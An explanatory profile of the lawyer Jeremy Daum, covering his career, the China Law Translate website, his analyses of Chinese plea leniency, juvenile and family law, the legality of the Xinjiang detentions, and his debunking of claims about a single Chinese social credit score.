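# Jeremy Daum: legal career, China Law Translate and the move into AI regulation

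## How did Jeremy Daum come to work on Chinese law and criminal justice?

Jeremy Daum is an American lawyer, a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, and the founder of China Law Translate (CLT), a free website of English translations of Chinese law. People who follow China's rules on artificial intelligence come across Daum's name because CLT publishes such rules in English and journalists ask Daum to explain them, as The Wire China did in March 2025.

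Daum began working on AI late in his career. As recently as March 2024, the online magazine ChinaFile listed his main research focus as criminal procedure, the rules for investigating, detaining, charging and trying people accused of crimes.

### From litigation to Kunming and Beijing

Most of the early dates come from one short faculty entry, Peking University Law School's *Jeremy L. Daum* (2015). Daum earned a Bachelor of Science at Arizona State University in 1997 and a J.D., the standard American law degree, at Washington University in St. Louis in 2005. He also worked on civil rights and employment discrimination lawsuits, according to re:publica's *Jeremy Daum*, a speaker profile from a 2019 conference, which gives no employer or dates. The known dates leave a gap of about a year after law school and another around 2008, so he probably did this work only briefly, unless some of it came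 before the law degree.

From 2006 to 2008 Daum was a managing translator in Kunming, the capital of Yunnan province in south-west China. He did this paid translation work before his academic research, so the later website seems more like a continuation of his earlier work.

In 2009 Daum joined New York University's US-Asia Law Institute as a senior research fellow. Jerome Cohen, a veteran American scholar of Chinese law, was the institute's founding director. In 2012 Daum took up a visiting post at Peking University.

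Daum had moved to Yale by 20 April 2015, when an interviewer introduced Daum as a senior research fellow at "the Yale China Law Center in Beijing" in China Law & Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China’s Laws?* (2015). Peking University's entry, dated 15 January 2015, still lists Daum at New York University, but universities are slow to update staff pages, and Daum may well have moved in 2014.

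### The Yale centre

Paul Gewirtz, a Yale law professor, founded the centre in 1999. He had earlier led the US-China legal cooperation initiative that Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin launched at their October 1997 summit, and the centre still acts partly as a go-between as well as a research institute. Gewirtz told the Yale Daily News in 2016 that its scholars worked with Chinese experts on administrative law, criminal law and judicial reform, taught courses at Yale, and helped arrange dialogues between senior figures from the two countries. The centre has since moved further into policy. In 2018 it began a joint programme with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to inform public debate on US-China relations, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2018).

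Yale's center was called The China Law Center in 2007, when the Hewlett Foundation gave it $10 million over five years, as reported in ChinaCSR's *US$10 Million Donation For The China Law Center Of Yale Law School* (2007). It has had its present name since March 2016. Joseph Tsai, a Yale law graduate and then executive vice chairman of the e-commerce company Alibaba, gave $30 million in honour of his father, Paul Tsai, the first student from Taiwan to earn Yale's research doctorate in law. Daum's later work on social credit mentions a credit score from an Alibaba affiliate. He was dismissive of that score in a February 2022 podcast interview, transcribed in The China Project's *How China’s laws and social credit system actually work* (2022).

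Daum worked for Yale from Beijing until the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. He told the podcast's host, Kaiser Kuo, that he left when the outbreak "was just getting started" because he expected travel to shut down. In 2022, Kuo assumed that Daum would go back once China reopened. In 2025, The Wire China described Daum as having returned to the United States after many years in China. ChinaFile's March 2024 profile places him in Beijing, but it shares whole phrases with the 2019 conference profile, and the editors probably reused the old location.

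ChinaFile and Lawfare's undated contributor page, *Jeremy Daum*, both give him two titles at the centre, senior fellow and senior research scholar. The Wire China's description of him from March 2025 is the most recent dated confirmation.

### Criminal procedure and the death penalty book

Within criminal procedure, Daum is particularly interested in the protection of suspects and defendants who are children or mentally ill. In Chinese criminal cases, the police have traditionally assembled a written file, usually with a confession in it, and the court has confirmed what the file contains. Xin He (2023), in *Plea Leniency and Prosecution Centredness in China’s Criminal Process*, quotes a popular saying that the police cook the rice, the prosecutors deliver it, and the judges eat it. A defence lawyer who wants a confession thrown out has to prove that the police used force or torture in an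 interrogation the lawyer did not attend. In this system, a fifteen-year-old or a person with a psychotic illness has very little chance of holding out against pressure to confess.

Daum's largest work from the New York years is a casebook on American death penalty law for Chinese readers, *The Contemporary American Struggle with Death Penalty Law: Selected Topics and Cases* (当代美国死刑法律之困境与探索：问题和案例选编). Chinese colleagues had asked to learn how other jurisdictions handle capital cases, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *U.S.-China Death Penalty Reform Project*, where the institute posted the full text in both languages. *Credits and Acknowledgements* lists Daum and Seth Gurgel, another fellow at the institute, as the authors. Chao Liu and Kuangyi Liu translated the book. The best available date is 2013, from a World Coalition Against the Death Penalty library entry that files the book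 as Cohen (2013), *The Contemporary American Struggle with Death Penalty Law*, although Jerome Cohen wrote only the introduction. The entry gives the day as 1 January, which looks like a placeholder.

Gurgel wrote five of the eight chapters and Daum wrote three, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Chapters*. Daum's chapters cover defendants with mental disorders, elderly defendants, and the role of victims in sentencing. The chapter on victims focuses on *Payne v. Tennessee*, the 1991 decision in which the US Supreme Court let juries in capital cases hear about the harm to a victim's family. The other two are about defendants whom a court might spare because of who they are, a concern that is also found throughout the work on Chinese procedure.

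Sharon Chaitin-Pollak, the book's editor, wrote in *Editor's Note* that the contributors disagreed about whether to keep capital punishment and aimed for "a relatively neutral lens". The book is not a campaign against the death penalty. The contributors printed long extracts from the judgments so that Chinese lawyers and students could see how American judges publicly explain their decisions. Any advocacy in the book is for this practice, and Chaitin-Pollak hoped readers would notice how much depends on higher courts publishing their reasons.

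She also described a kind of translation problem that Daum would later face daily. American appeal courts use the term "guilt phase" for the part of a capital trial that decides guilt. Many defence lawyers dislike the label because the defendant is still presumed innocent at that point. The natural Chinese translation, 定罪阶段, literally means "conviction phase", but to a Chinese lawyer it leaves acquittal possible. The team kept the term and explained it. Elsewhere, the translators added footnotes when one word could not convey the legal meaning.

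### Plea leniency

The casebook introduced American law to China, but Daum has also explained a Chinese reform, plea leniency, to readers abroad. He did so first in an overview of the pilot programme, which CLT published in April 2018, and then in a June 2021 essay, *A plea for greater reform and engagement*.

The scheme offers a lighter sentence to suspects who acknowledge guilt and accept the punishment that the prosecutor proposes, either a fixed term or a range. Acknowledging guilt means confessing honestly and not disputing the charges. The prosecutor writes the terms into an affidavit, and a defence lawyer witnesses it. Suspects without a lawyer get a duty lawyer. The authorities also consider whether the suspect has apologised sincerely and compensated the victim adequately. The sentence usually falls by 10 to 30 per cent, a figure that Xin He takes from Daum's 2018 overview.

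China piloted plea leniency in 18 cities from 2016 and wrote it into the Criminal Procedure Law in October 2018. About 21 per cent of criminal cases used it in January 2019, and nearly 87 per cent did by 2020. Its use has stayed near that level, and Mou (2024), in *Leniency for pleading guilty and acceptance of punishment*, puts its share at more than 80 per cent of criminal cases. In the first eleven months of 2021, courts accepted about 97 per cent of the sentences prosecutors proposed.

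In the 2022 interview, Kuo called plea leniency "a clear, direct borrowing from the U.S." Daum did not repeat the phrase. He answered that Chinese reformers study foreign systems, including their criminal law, and adapt what they agree with and think feasible. He had seen some of this first-hand, having lectured to more than 300 Chinese prosecutors at once on how the United States handles plea bargaining. The lecture is good evidence that the institution that came to run plea leniency was interested in the American system. It is weaker evidence that plea leniency came from there, because the scheme also has clear Chinese origins. Xin He traces it to an existing fast-track procedure for minor cases, and describes it as a repair to the much older policy of "leniency for those who confess", which suspects had learned not to trust. Xin He also argues that it differs fundamentally from plea bargaining.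 The requirement not to dispute the charges supports this view, since negotiating over the charge is a large part of what American defence lawyers do.

Daum has expressed measured concern about what the reform means for defendants. In the 2021 essay, he warned that it could "undermine the already limited protections afforded to China's criminal defendants" and encourage false confessions. Other scholars have gone further. In *Haste Makes Waste* (2022), Enshen Li disputes the official claim that the system advances human rights along with efficiency, and in his subtitle he calls it "doomed to fail". Xin He thinks Daum's warning understates the change. In his account, prosecutors have replaced the police as the dominant party, the trial has become a formality, and wrongful convictions are now harder to detect because so few defendants appeal.

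Daum's and He's positions are closer than they sound. Daum was writing about the risk to the individual defendant and He about which institution holds the power, and a court that confirms 97 per cent of proposed sentences is worrying for both reasons. But the speed of the rollout favours the stronger reading, because a procedure used in nearly nine in ten cases within two years of becoming law is no longer an option that some defendants choose.

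### Children, families and the state

Juvenile justice led Daum from criminal law to Chinese law on children more broadly, which he described in the same interview as having undergone a functional overhaul within three or four years. Most of that overhaul came through three statutes. The revised Law on the Protection of Minors sets out what each part of society owes to children, with separate chapters for family, school, society, the internet, government and the courts. The Law on Preventing Juvenile Delinquency covers minors' own behaviour. The newest, the Family Education Promotion Law, concerns how parents bring up their children. The legislature passed it on 23 October 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *Family Education Promotion Law of China (2021)*.

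Daum reads the three together as turning child-rearing into a duty owed to society. Article 14 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Family Education Promotion* (2021), in China Daily's English text, gives parents the primary responsibility for educating their children at home. Once parents have a legal duty, officials can investigate a breach of it and, in bad cases, remove the child. Much of this is ordinary child protection. Daum pointed out that the Chinese state had long been reluctant to intervene in the home, even over domestic violence, and that preventing sexual abuse was among the main reasons it had begun to.

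The difficulty is that a state which enforces the best interests of the child has to decide what those are. Daum noted that the family education law's list of what parents should teach begins with love of the Party and the socialist system. He also saw less explicit preferences in the text, for instance that biological parents should raise their children themselves and not leave them with grandparents or other carers, as many migrant workers do. He said the limits on video games that had puzzled foreign observers in 2021 were a small extension of this approach.

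The child-protection statute also has a political purpose. Under its first article, in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Protection of Minors* (2020), the law aims to protect children's health and rights and to train them to be "builders of and successors to the socialist cause". So Daum's account, in which protection comes first and creates an opening for the values, may make the sequence sound more accidental than it was. When Kuo asked whether culture was driving politics or politics was driving culture, Daum said he was not sure he could separate the two.

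### The argument for legal exchange

Daum has spent most of his career on projects that bring Chinese and American lawyers together, and he has had to defend the idea as relations between the two governments soured. His defence is partly historical. China largely rebuilt its legal system from 1979, in a hurry, and its drafters looked abroad for models. Foreign lawyers who came to explain their own systems had an attentive audience.

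The other part is what Americans gain from it. Daum told Kuo that he often comes across a Chinese rule, thinks it crazy, then looks up the American equivalent and finds that it is the same. Without the foreign example, he would not have questioned the rule at home. For him, learning from China means looking at a Chinese law, deciding whether he agrees with it and, if not, working out why, rather than copying it. He acknowledged that the interest is mostly one-way and said he could not imagine American prosecutors sitting through a lecture on Chinese practice.

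Daum defends engagement with China in the sense of contact between people, including lawyers. The usual objection is that the United States tried engagement for decades and China did not liberalise. Daum said he had learned that most people who talk about engagement mean trade and open markets, and he agreed that anyone who expected those to bring political reform had misunderstood, since access to consumer goods "is not going to start a revolution". Chinese leaders want stability, which depends on legitimacy, and they have tried to earn some of that legitimacy by improving the law. On that view, foreign lawyers can be useful without anyone expecting them to change the regime.

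This answers the argument about trade, but it is less effective against people who doubt legal exchange itself. Jerome Cohen, the founder of Daum's old institute, gave one of the sharpest statements of that doubt in an essay for the *Virginia Journal of International Law Online*. Judging the lawyers' programme by its own standard, he called the American response to Chinese requests for legal cooperation "generally successful" but conceded that it had not diminished the Communist Party's preference for arbitrary detention over due process.

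Supporters point to smaller results. Jamie Horsley (2020), a colleague of Daum's at Yale, argued in a paper for Brookings that official legal cooperation had made Chinese procedures more predictable for American businesses and Chinese citizens, and had let diplomats raise human rights in less heated, technical legal terms. Daum's best example of the latter concerns Xinjiang, the region where China has locked up large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. When reports of mass detentions emerged, he went through the published regulations and found no legal basis for holding people. Critics could then question Beijing in terms of China's own law, and they sometimes got answers. But the authorities also revised the regulations to supply a justification, which Daum considered inadequate, and as far as his account goes, the questioning did not get anyone released.

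The conditions for exchange have also changed since Daum began. He told Kuo that Chinese lawyers once saw themselves as students of countries further ahead, but that this had faded as the United States came to look less stable. He thought individual scholars would keep studying American law while China increasingly tried to innovate for itself. In November 2022, Daum and Moritz Rudolf discussed the consequences in an article called "The Global Ambitions of Chinese Law". The summary in Project Syndicate's *Jeremy Daum* calls the difficulty of cooperating with Western legal systems "as technical as it is political".

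## What is China Law Translate, and why did Daum start it?

China Law Translate shows Chinese laws, regulations and drafts beside English translations, which readers can edit if they think they are wrong. Daum started the site in 2013. In the 2015 interview with China Law & Policy, he said his motive was "pure selfishness", since he used the translations constantly himself.

Daum wanted to fix the duplication of work among specialists in Chinese law, who kept translating the same documents and rarely shared the results. An organisation would translate a regulation for one meeting or court case and never use the translation again. Hiring professional translators was expensive, and an expert still had to check their work. A few commercial services sold translations to subscribers, but these mostly covered business law.

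In 2013 there was a great deal of new text to translate. The revised Criminal Procedure Law had 290 articles, and the supreme court (548 articles), the national prosecution office (708) and the police ministry (376) had each issued their own rules for applying it. Anyone who wanted to know how a Chinese criminal case was supposed to run therefore had 1,922 articles to read, less than a sixth of them in the law itself.

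Daum also translated journalism. In July 2013, China Law & Policy pointed its readers to two Chinese news articles on the "new blog", both about severely mentally ill people whose families kept them in cages. One of the reporters put the number in Hebei province alone at 100,000, without giving a source.

### How it works

The software splits each document into sentences. A volunteer opens the translation mode, clicks on a sentence and types in the English. Once the volunteer approves the change, every later visitor sees the new version. Volunteers don't have to finish a document, and untranslated sentences stay in Chinese. Daum hoped that people looking for one article of a law would translate it if it had no translation yet, so that the next person could use it.

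The site records every change to every sentence, so Daum can undo vandalism. Volunteers argue about wording in the comments, and in the early years they could also attach notes to particular passages. Daum wanted these discussions to produce standard English versions of terms that exist only in Chinese law. That was ambitious, because even Chinese-speaking jurisdictions differ in their legal terminology. In *English Translation of Legislative Terms in China*, Qu compares mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, including different terms with the same meaning and similar terms with different meanings.

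At first anyone could edit anonymously, and most contributors did. Those who logged in got credit in the history of each sentence, and frequent users could earn badges or a T-shirt. By 2022 Daum required an account, explaining to The China Project that he liked to know who had done the translations. Requiring an account makes it easier to judge how far to trust an edit, but it probably also puts off readers who only want to fix a typo.

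### Too few translators

Daum had expected more people to be able to translate Chinese law. The work requires knowing both legal systems, because many words that look equivalent are not. To an American, for example, "detention" usually suggests holding a suspect before trial, but in China it can also be a punishment that the police impose without going to court.

The offence of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" (寻衅滋事) shows how much can depend on this. China Digital Times quotes a Chinese text on the lighter, administrative version, which then carried five to ten days' detention and a fine of up to 500 renminbi, or ten to fifteen days and up to 1,000 renminbi in serious cases. A conviction for the offence of the same name in the Criminal Law can mean prison. If a translator writes only that someone was "detained for picking quarrels", the reader can't tell whether the alleged offence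 was administrative or criminal.

By April 2015 only about 1 per cent of visitors had ever opened the translation panel. A low share is normal for a site that relies on volunteers, and Daum did not say how many visitors there were, so the 1 per cent could still have been many people. In 2022 he said that the site had not had many consistent translators, and that most helpers joined for a while, worked on a few documents and left. He had never meant it to take up so much of his time. CLT seems to have become closer to a free publication that he runs with occasional help than to the crowd project he planned.

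The site also attracted readers Daum had not planned for. About 20 per cent of its traffic in 2015 came from people in China who had their computers set to Chinese and were reading Chinese law in Chinese, even though China's internet firewall made the site slow. Daum guessed that they came because CLT put the whole text of a law on one page, while other sites split laws over several pages, which made them hard to search.

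### Can readers rely on the translations?

When the interviewer asked how he guaranteed accuracy, Daum laughed and said that he didn't. CLT's early description of itself, quoted in The Living Library's *China Law Translate (CLT)*, warned that some texts might be incomplete or "translated less than fluently". Daum's answer is that any reader can correct a mistake. This works only if enough competent readers bother, and 99 per cent of visitors never opened the panel, so errors that Daum missed could easily have stayed up for a long time. The better safeguard is probably that the site keeps the original Chinese text, as ChinaFile notes, so anyone who reads Chinese can check a sentence before relying on it.

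Nobody seems to have published a test of CLT's accuracy against professional work, so the main evidence is who uses it. By 2015 its users included the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the US Congress. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP condemns "Legalization" of internment camps* (2018) referred readers to CLT's English text within two days of Xinjiang revising its rules on extremism in October 2018. Dui Hua, a human rights foundation, used CLT translations for a side-by-side comparison when Xinjiang issued new rules on religion that took effect in February 2024. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an entry in a research archive, reprints CLT's version of the generative AI measures. This use shows that careful people find the translations good enough to work with, though it may also show that they had few alternatives.

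There is no public record of how many documents the site holds today, who pays for it or whether Daum uses machine translation. He did not say in either interview, and The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025) describes the site only as a host of open-source translations and analysis. Machine translation would be an obvious remedy for a shortage of volunteers, but Cao (2023), in *On the challenges of legal translation*, counts its growing use among the field's new difficulties.

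### Public law, drafts and commentary

CLT concentrates on public law, the rules that govern how the state treats people, and leaves most business law to the paid services. It also translates drafts, which other translators tend to skip because the text may change. Its busiest pages in 2015 included the drafts of the domestic violence and counter-terrorism laws and the verdict against Xu Zhiyong, a prominent legal activist.

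Daum also writes commentary. One of his most-read early pieces explained the crime of picking quarrels, which the authorities had used to detain several well-known activists. The offence is worded so loosely that a translation alone tells a reader little. In *Picking Quarrels*, Luo reviewed hundreds of verdicts and concluded that the authorities could bring the charge against almost anyone living in China. A senior supreme court judge partly agreed, finding that local courts tended to apply the offence too broadly, according to Caixin Global's *The Charge of Picking Quarrels and Provoking Trouble Has Been Abused* (2023).

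### Does the law matter in a one-party state?

In the 2022 interview, Kaiser Kuo asked Daum why anyone should study the text of Chinese law if the Communist Party can do what it likes. An offence that fits almost anyone raises that question, which is awkward for a site devoted to the law's exact words.

Daum accepts part of the objection. Under the rule of law, people have rights and can use the law to challenge the government. China is usually described as having rule by law, in which the government issues rules and everyone else has to follow them. He thinks such rules are still worth reading because they show what the government is going to do. When people say that Chinese law is just whatever the Party wants, he replies that they should read it to find out what the Party wants. He said that after years of reading the new regulations that come out every week, fewer things about China surprised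 him. Officials work from five-year plans, and a reader can often match a new regulation to the item in the plan that called for it.

This reply is sensible but hard to check. Daum did not give Kuo a list of events he had predicted from published rules, and warning signs are easier to find afterwards.

Kuo then raised Xinjiang, where the authorities had detained hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps more than a million, without trial. The regional legislature adopted a "de-extremification" regulation on 29 March 2017, which took effect on 1 April. It listed fifteen kinds of speech and behaviour as signs of radicalisation. Daum mentioned abnormally long beards, and said the list was clearly meant to cover anyone who showed religious tendencies. The Uyghur Human Rights Project condemned the regulation on 6 April in *China's Codification of Repression Continues with "De-Extremification Measures"*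 (2017).

This was little use as advance notice, though. The detention campaign began that same month, according to Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs, Legal Experts Dismiss Chinese Legal Move to Justify Re-education Camps*. An attentive reader in the first days of April could have worked out who was at risk, but probably not that the state was about to lock up so many of them. Some of the most important evidence was never meant for publication. Zenz (2021), in *Evidence of the Chinese Central Government's Knowledge...*, uses documents leaked to the New York Times in 2019 to trace the groundwork to President Xi Jinping's visit to the region in April 2014.

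### Were the Xinjiang detentions legal under Chinese law?

Daum's argument is much stronger when he uses the law to judge what the authorities did. China Law & Policy's *Let's Take Another Look* (2021) sets out the reasoning, which Daum and Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, had each published in 2018. China's Counter-Terrorism Law gives the authorities two ways to hold someone. If they suspect a crime, they have to prosecute it through the courts. For certain minor conduct listed in the law, the police can detain a person for up to 15 days without going to court. The camps held people for months or years without trial, which neither option allows. A regional regulation cannot add a third option, because only a national statute can authorize taking away a person's liberty.

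In *No, New Xinjiang Legislation Does not Legalize Detention Centers* (2018), Clarke traces the rule about national statutes to Article 37 of the constitution and Articles 8 and 9 of the Law on Legislation. Human Rights Watch agrees in *Eradicating Ideological Viruses* (2018) that the camps had no basis in Chinese law.

In October 2018 Xinjiang revised the regulation so that local governments could set up "education and training centres" for people influenced by extremism. Cui (2018) reported in *Xinjiang fighting extremist thought*, in the state-run China Daily, that the authorities released the full text on the day it took effect. Dolkun Isa of the World Uygur Congress, an exile group, pointed out in the South China Morning Post's *China changes law to recognise 're-education camps' in Xinjiang* that the measures had already been in use for over a year. The policy therefore came before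 the published rule, whereas Daum's argument about prediction depends on the rule coming first.

Some journalists took the revision at face value, as in the news story *China region gives legal basis for Muslim internment camps*. Clarke replied that Xinjiang's legislature had no power to authorise detention. Even if it had, the new text did not authorise holding anyone by force or set out how officials should decide whom to send. He wrote that if mentioning training centres in a regulation made everything done in them legal, torture there would be legal too.

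CLT reached the same conclusion in a note that The New Arab (2021) quotes, adding that the central authorities had probably approved the revision and that "further legal basis may be forthcoming". This was a reasonable guess, because earlier in 2018 the national legislature had passed a law that gave a proper legal basis to detention by the Party's disciplinary investigators, who had been holding people without one. But no such law for the camps had appeared by August 2021, when Daum told China Law & Policy that the regional rules were still not a sufficient basis.

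Daum believes that legal criticism pushed the authorities into revising the rules, because they want to keep a "fig leaf of legality". The timing fits his account, since the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect places the amendment amid criticism that the detentions had no basis in Chinese law. But governments and campaigners were making many other complaints about Xinjiang at the time, so it is hard to say how much the legal criticism contributed.

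From 2019 the government tried another defence, presenting the camps in a series of white papers as a lenient alternative to prosecution. Daum objected that officials offered this "choice" even to people whose conduct carried at most 15 days in detention, and who then spent much longer in a camp. Refusing was hardly realistic either, because the courts convict 99.9 per cent of defendants.

So Xinjiang supports a narrower claim than the one Daum started with. Someone who knows the statutes can show that an official's claim of legality is false, but there is no sign that the law restrained officials. A sounder legal basis might not have helped the detainees either. The New Arab reported sentences of 12 to 25 years, following long periods of "vocational training", for acts such as praying or having a religious app on a phone. Those people were imprisoned, at least on paper, through the process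 Chinese law requires.

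## What did Daum find about China's social credit system?

Daum began looking into social credit because of his work on criminal procedure. The social credit system is China's set of programmes for recording and sharing data on whether firms and people comply with their legal obligations. Some people on its blacklists cannot buy plane tickets. Daum wanted to know whether officials were using the system to punish people without going through the courts. He told The China Project that he quickly found they were not. He also found that almost everything he read about the system was wrong. Foreign media described a score that rated every citizen's conduct, but no such score existed.

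Daum says that social credit imposes no new obligations. People are blacklisted for breaking a rule that already applied to them, usually after a fine or a court judgment that they could contest, so officials were not using social credit to replace criminal trials. They were, however, adding punishments whose legal basis was doubtful. In China Law & Policy's two-part interview *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018), Daum said that Chinese lawyers were still arguing about whether the aviation regulator had any legal power to ban someone from flying over an unpaid court judgment.

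### What the system consists of

The government's plan for 2014 to 2020 put several loosely related projects under one name, including ordinary financial credit reporting. Daum had heard estimates that two thirds of the population had no profile in the banks' credit system, which makes it hard for them to borrow. The central bank keeps personal credit reports, but in 2018 these listed debts and assets without a score.

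The government also runs campaigns to promote honesty, with lessons in schools and awards for model citizens. A display near Daum's home showed photographs of three "model families". He guessed that they had received a fruit basket.

Daum considers a third project, which he calls credit regulation, to be the core of the system. Chinese regulators already hold records of permits, fines, inspections and court judgments. They now file these under a single number for each company or person, share them with other agencies and publish many of them. Firms that have broken the rules can expect more scrutiny than those with clean records. Daum often gives the example of food safety, where a company caught selling unsafe food used to be able to register under a new name and keep operating. With linked records, regulators can still see its managers' history for a time after they move to another company.

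The social credit system's technology is basic. The rules call for ordinary spreadsheets and little or no automation, according to *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!*, Asia Society's summary of a 2020 discussion between Daum and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium.

Daum explains why regulators would not want one overall score by comparing it to the hygiene grades that New York restaurants display in their windows. Diners read the grade to learn whether the food is safe. If the city also counted the owner's tax record, or how often the chef visited his grandmother, a dirty kitchen could earn a good grade. A single score would cause the same problem for a food inspector, because it would hide the details that made the records useful.

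The argument works better for citizens than for companies. In *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*, an October 2021 article for the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, Daum wrote that national appraisals rate a firm's overall legal compliance as excellent, good, fair or poor. Chinese regulators evidently see some use in a single grade. Daum's explanation was that a firm's record in other areas may show how willing it is to follow rules in general. The appraisals use only government records and what firms choose to disclose, so they are very different from a rating of how somebody lives.

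### Blacklists, Sesame Credit and local points

Much of the confusion about the system comes from treating separate things as one. Chinese regulators keep separate blacklists for serious violations in particular industries. Agreements between ministries let agencies in other fields add their own penalties. For example, a company blacklisted for selling tainted food may have trouble getting permission to run a securities business. These other agencies rarely impose outright bans, because they usually have no authority over the original offence. They mostly count the blacklisting against a firm when deciding on permits, contracts or subsidies.

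The courts' blacklist is much harsher. It began in 2013 and covers judgment defaulters, people who can obey a court judgment but refuse to. They can't buy plane tickets, ride the best trains or send their children to expensive private schools. Foreign reporters often mistook this list for the whole system. Daum recalled that the courts had added more than 220,000 people in September 2018 alone. People can get off the list by doing what the court ordered or by proving that they can't. In one place, anyone who phones a listed person hears a recorded warning before the call connects.

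Daum objects to parts of the system. When a company defaults, the courts can blacklist its chief executive, whose child then cannot go to private school. The courts also tend to impose the same restrictions whatever the judgment was about. Someone who defies a court order to formally apologize or visit their mother can face the same limits as a polluter who has not cleaned up an environmental disaster.

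Sesame Credit is a private product from Ant Financial, an affiliate of Alibaba. The central authorities let eight companies experiment with ways of judging whether people with no borrowing history would repay a loan. Sesame Credit's score mostly measured how much people used Alibaba's shopping and payment services, which is a poor guide to whether they repay their debts and gave the company a reason to favour its own customers. None of the eight got a licence. Daum called Sesame Credit "a loyalty or rewards program with amazing swagger". Users with high scores could skip deposits at partner companies, and users with low scores faced no penalties.

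Some local governments do score their residents. In Verfassungsblog's *Untrustworthy* (2019), Daum put the number at a few dozen regions, and the rewards he found were small, such as free lawn mowing or, at the extreme, a larger share of a village's farming profits. Shanghai has an app that gives a score, but using it is voluntary. Daum found no mention of the app or any score in the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Social Credit* (2017), which set out the city's actual rules. In 2022 he added that the central authorities had ruled out any punishment based on such scores.

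He went too far, however, when he wrote in 2019 that residents lose points in these schemes for violating legal obligations and not for their behaviour more broadly. *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a brief from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, examines a 2019 scheme in a city of a million people. The scheme had 124 rules that rewarded residents and 265 that punished them. Existing laws and regulations covered 66 per cent of the offences, and the other 90 or so concerned morals and social life. Local officials could also adapt the scoring to a campaign such as zero-Covid faster than anyone could change a law. Daum had been more accurate in 2018, when he described some of the schemes as holistic and said they counted charity work as well as crimes.

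### From CLT posts to *China Brief*

Daum first published this research in a CLT series called "Giving Credit". In December 2017 he compared the regulations of Shanghai, Hebei, Hubei and Zhejiang, and in January 2018 he looked at their safeguards. All four regulations defined social credit in terms of compliance with laws and contracts, and agencies could not collect information on religion, blood type or medical history for social credit purposes. China Digital Times' *Jeremy Daum on China's Social Credit System* (2018) reprints extracts from the series.

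Daum was more worried in these early posts than his reputation as a debunker would suggest. He called the criteria for blacklisting "unnervingly vague" and thought the limits on spending looked vindictive. His sharpest warning was about a rule requiring companies that run online chat groups to grade their users and adjust the service to the grade. A company could restrict someone's access without any court or official finding a violation. It also had a strong incentive to be strict, since it risked trouble for being too lenient and almost none for being too harsh. Daum called this "very new and very dangerous", and thought it was where social credit came closest to the nightmare described in the press.

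By the autumn of 2018, Daum was mostly arguing with the press and politicians. After US Vice President Mike Pence called the system "Orwellian" in a speech, Daum replied in a podcast that he had found "pretty mundane regulatory law with only a few new wrinkles" (quoted in The China Project's *Social credit system*, 2018).

Daum still raised concerns in the second half of the China Law & Policy interview that November. He said real-name registration, which links phones and internet accounts to a person's legal identity, could expose gay people, Christians and anyone else with an unpopular way of life. He also mentioned a fear that officials would extend the courts' wide range of penalties to other offences, until people who broke the rules became something like outlaws. He didn't think this was happening yet.

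The 2019 article was a reply to Wessel Reijers, who had defined social credit systems by their surveillance, scoring, and rewards and punishments. Daum argued that this definition did not fit China's system very well. He also thought exaggerated accounts of the system did harm outside China, because people who picture an all-seeing algorithm there will accept almost anything milder at home.

Daum's discussion with Schaefer took place on 24 November 2020, according to Asia Society's *Demystifying China's Social Credit System* (2020). Most coverage had said the system would be fully running in 2020, and both speakers thought the government had done most of what it planned. Daum conceded that the campaign for honesty was the vaguest part.

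In the *China Brief* article, Daum discussed two drafts that the government had released in July 2021, one listing the data that agencies could use and the other the penalties they could impose. The data list left out children's records. It also stopped agencies from using minor offences, such as running red lights or dodging fares on public transport, unless the case was serious or malicious. Some local schemes had counted these offences. Every penalty needed a basis in law or policy documents. Daum read the drafts as confirmation that social credit extends existing law and does not make rules of its own. The drafts are good evidence of what the central government wanted but weaker evidence of what local officials were doing. The ban on counting minor offences suggests that some local officials had gone further than the central government wanted.

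### Why the score story spread

Daum's article responded to Hoffman's (2017) claim in *Managing the State*, which *China Brief* itself had published, that social credit uses big data "to monitor, shape and rate" people's behaviour. Daum thinks early accounts like this conflated the blacklists, the honesty campaigns and the private scores. Sesame Credit's promoters added to the confusion by boasting that their data could show who was trustworthy.

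He also thinks people were ready to believe the story. An episode of the television series *Black Mirror* had already shown a society in which everyone rates everyone else, and other fiction had used similar ideas. The term "social credit" gave people a name for something they already feared. The story then spread back to China, where people who know there is no such score joke online about losing social credit points. Daum believes it even reached the people writing AI rules abroad. By 2022 he had given up hope of putting an end to it.

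This explanation probably places too little blame on the Chinese government. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, describes the Communist Party's vision of using data to make society trustworthy and finds that it has often clashed with what officials managed to build. Foreign journalists who took this vision literally were wrong about the system in practice, but the Party did have the ambition they described.

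### How well Daum's account holds up

Other specialists agree with Daum that there is no score, although some of them have ties to him. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden, reached similar conclusions in DigiChina's *China’s ‘Social Credit System’ Isn’t What It Sometimes Seems*, and thanked Daum for his help. Jamie Horsley, whose work on legal cooperation Brookings published, is Daum's colleague at Yale, and Daum deferred to her on how personal credit reports work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never spoken to each other.

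Creemers also describes social credit more broadly, as a set of incentives to follow both the law and the Party's view of civic virtue in everyday life, whereas Daum usually limits it to following the law. The Stanford findings support Creemers, at least on local schemes.

*China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the German research institute MERICS, is a more independent check on Daum's account. Its researchers found that the system was the least digitised of China's tech-driven monitoring schemes and that private technology firms had no part in developing it, which fits what Daum had been saying. They also make the strongest criticism of the system as it really is. Companies and individuals have to navigate many different rules, lists and ratings, and the researchers saw an "acute risk" that "credit" would become an arbitrary term, with punishments out of proportion to the offence.

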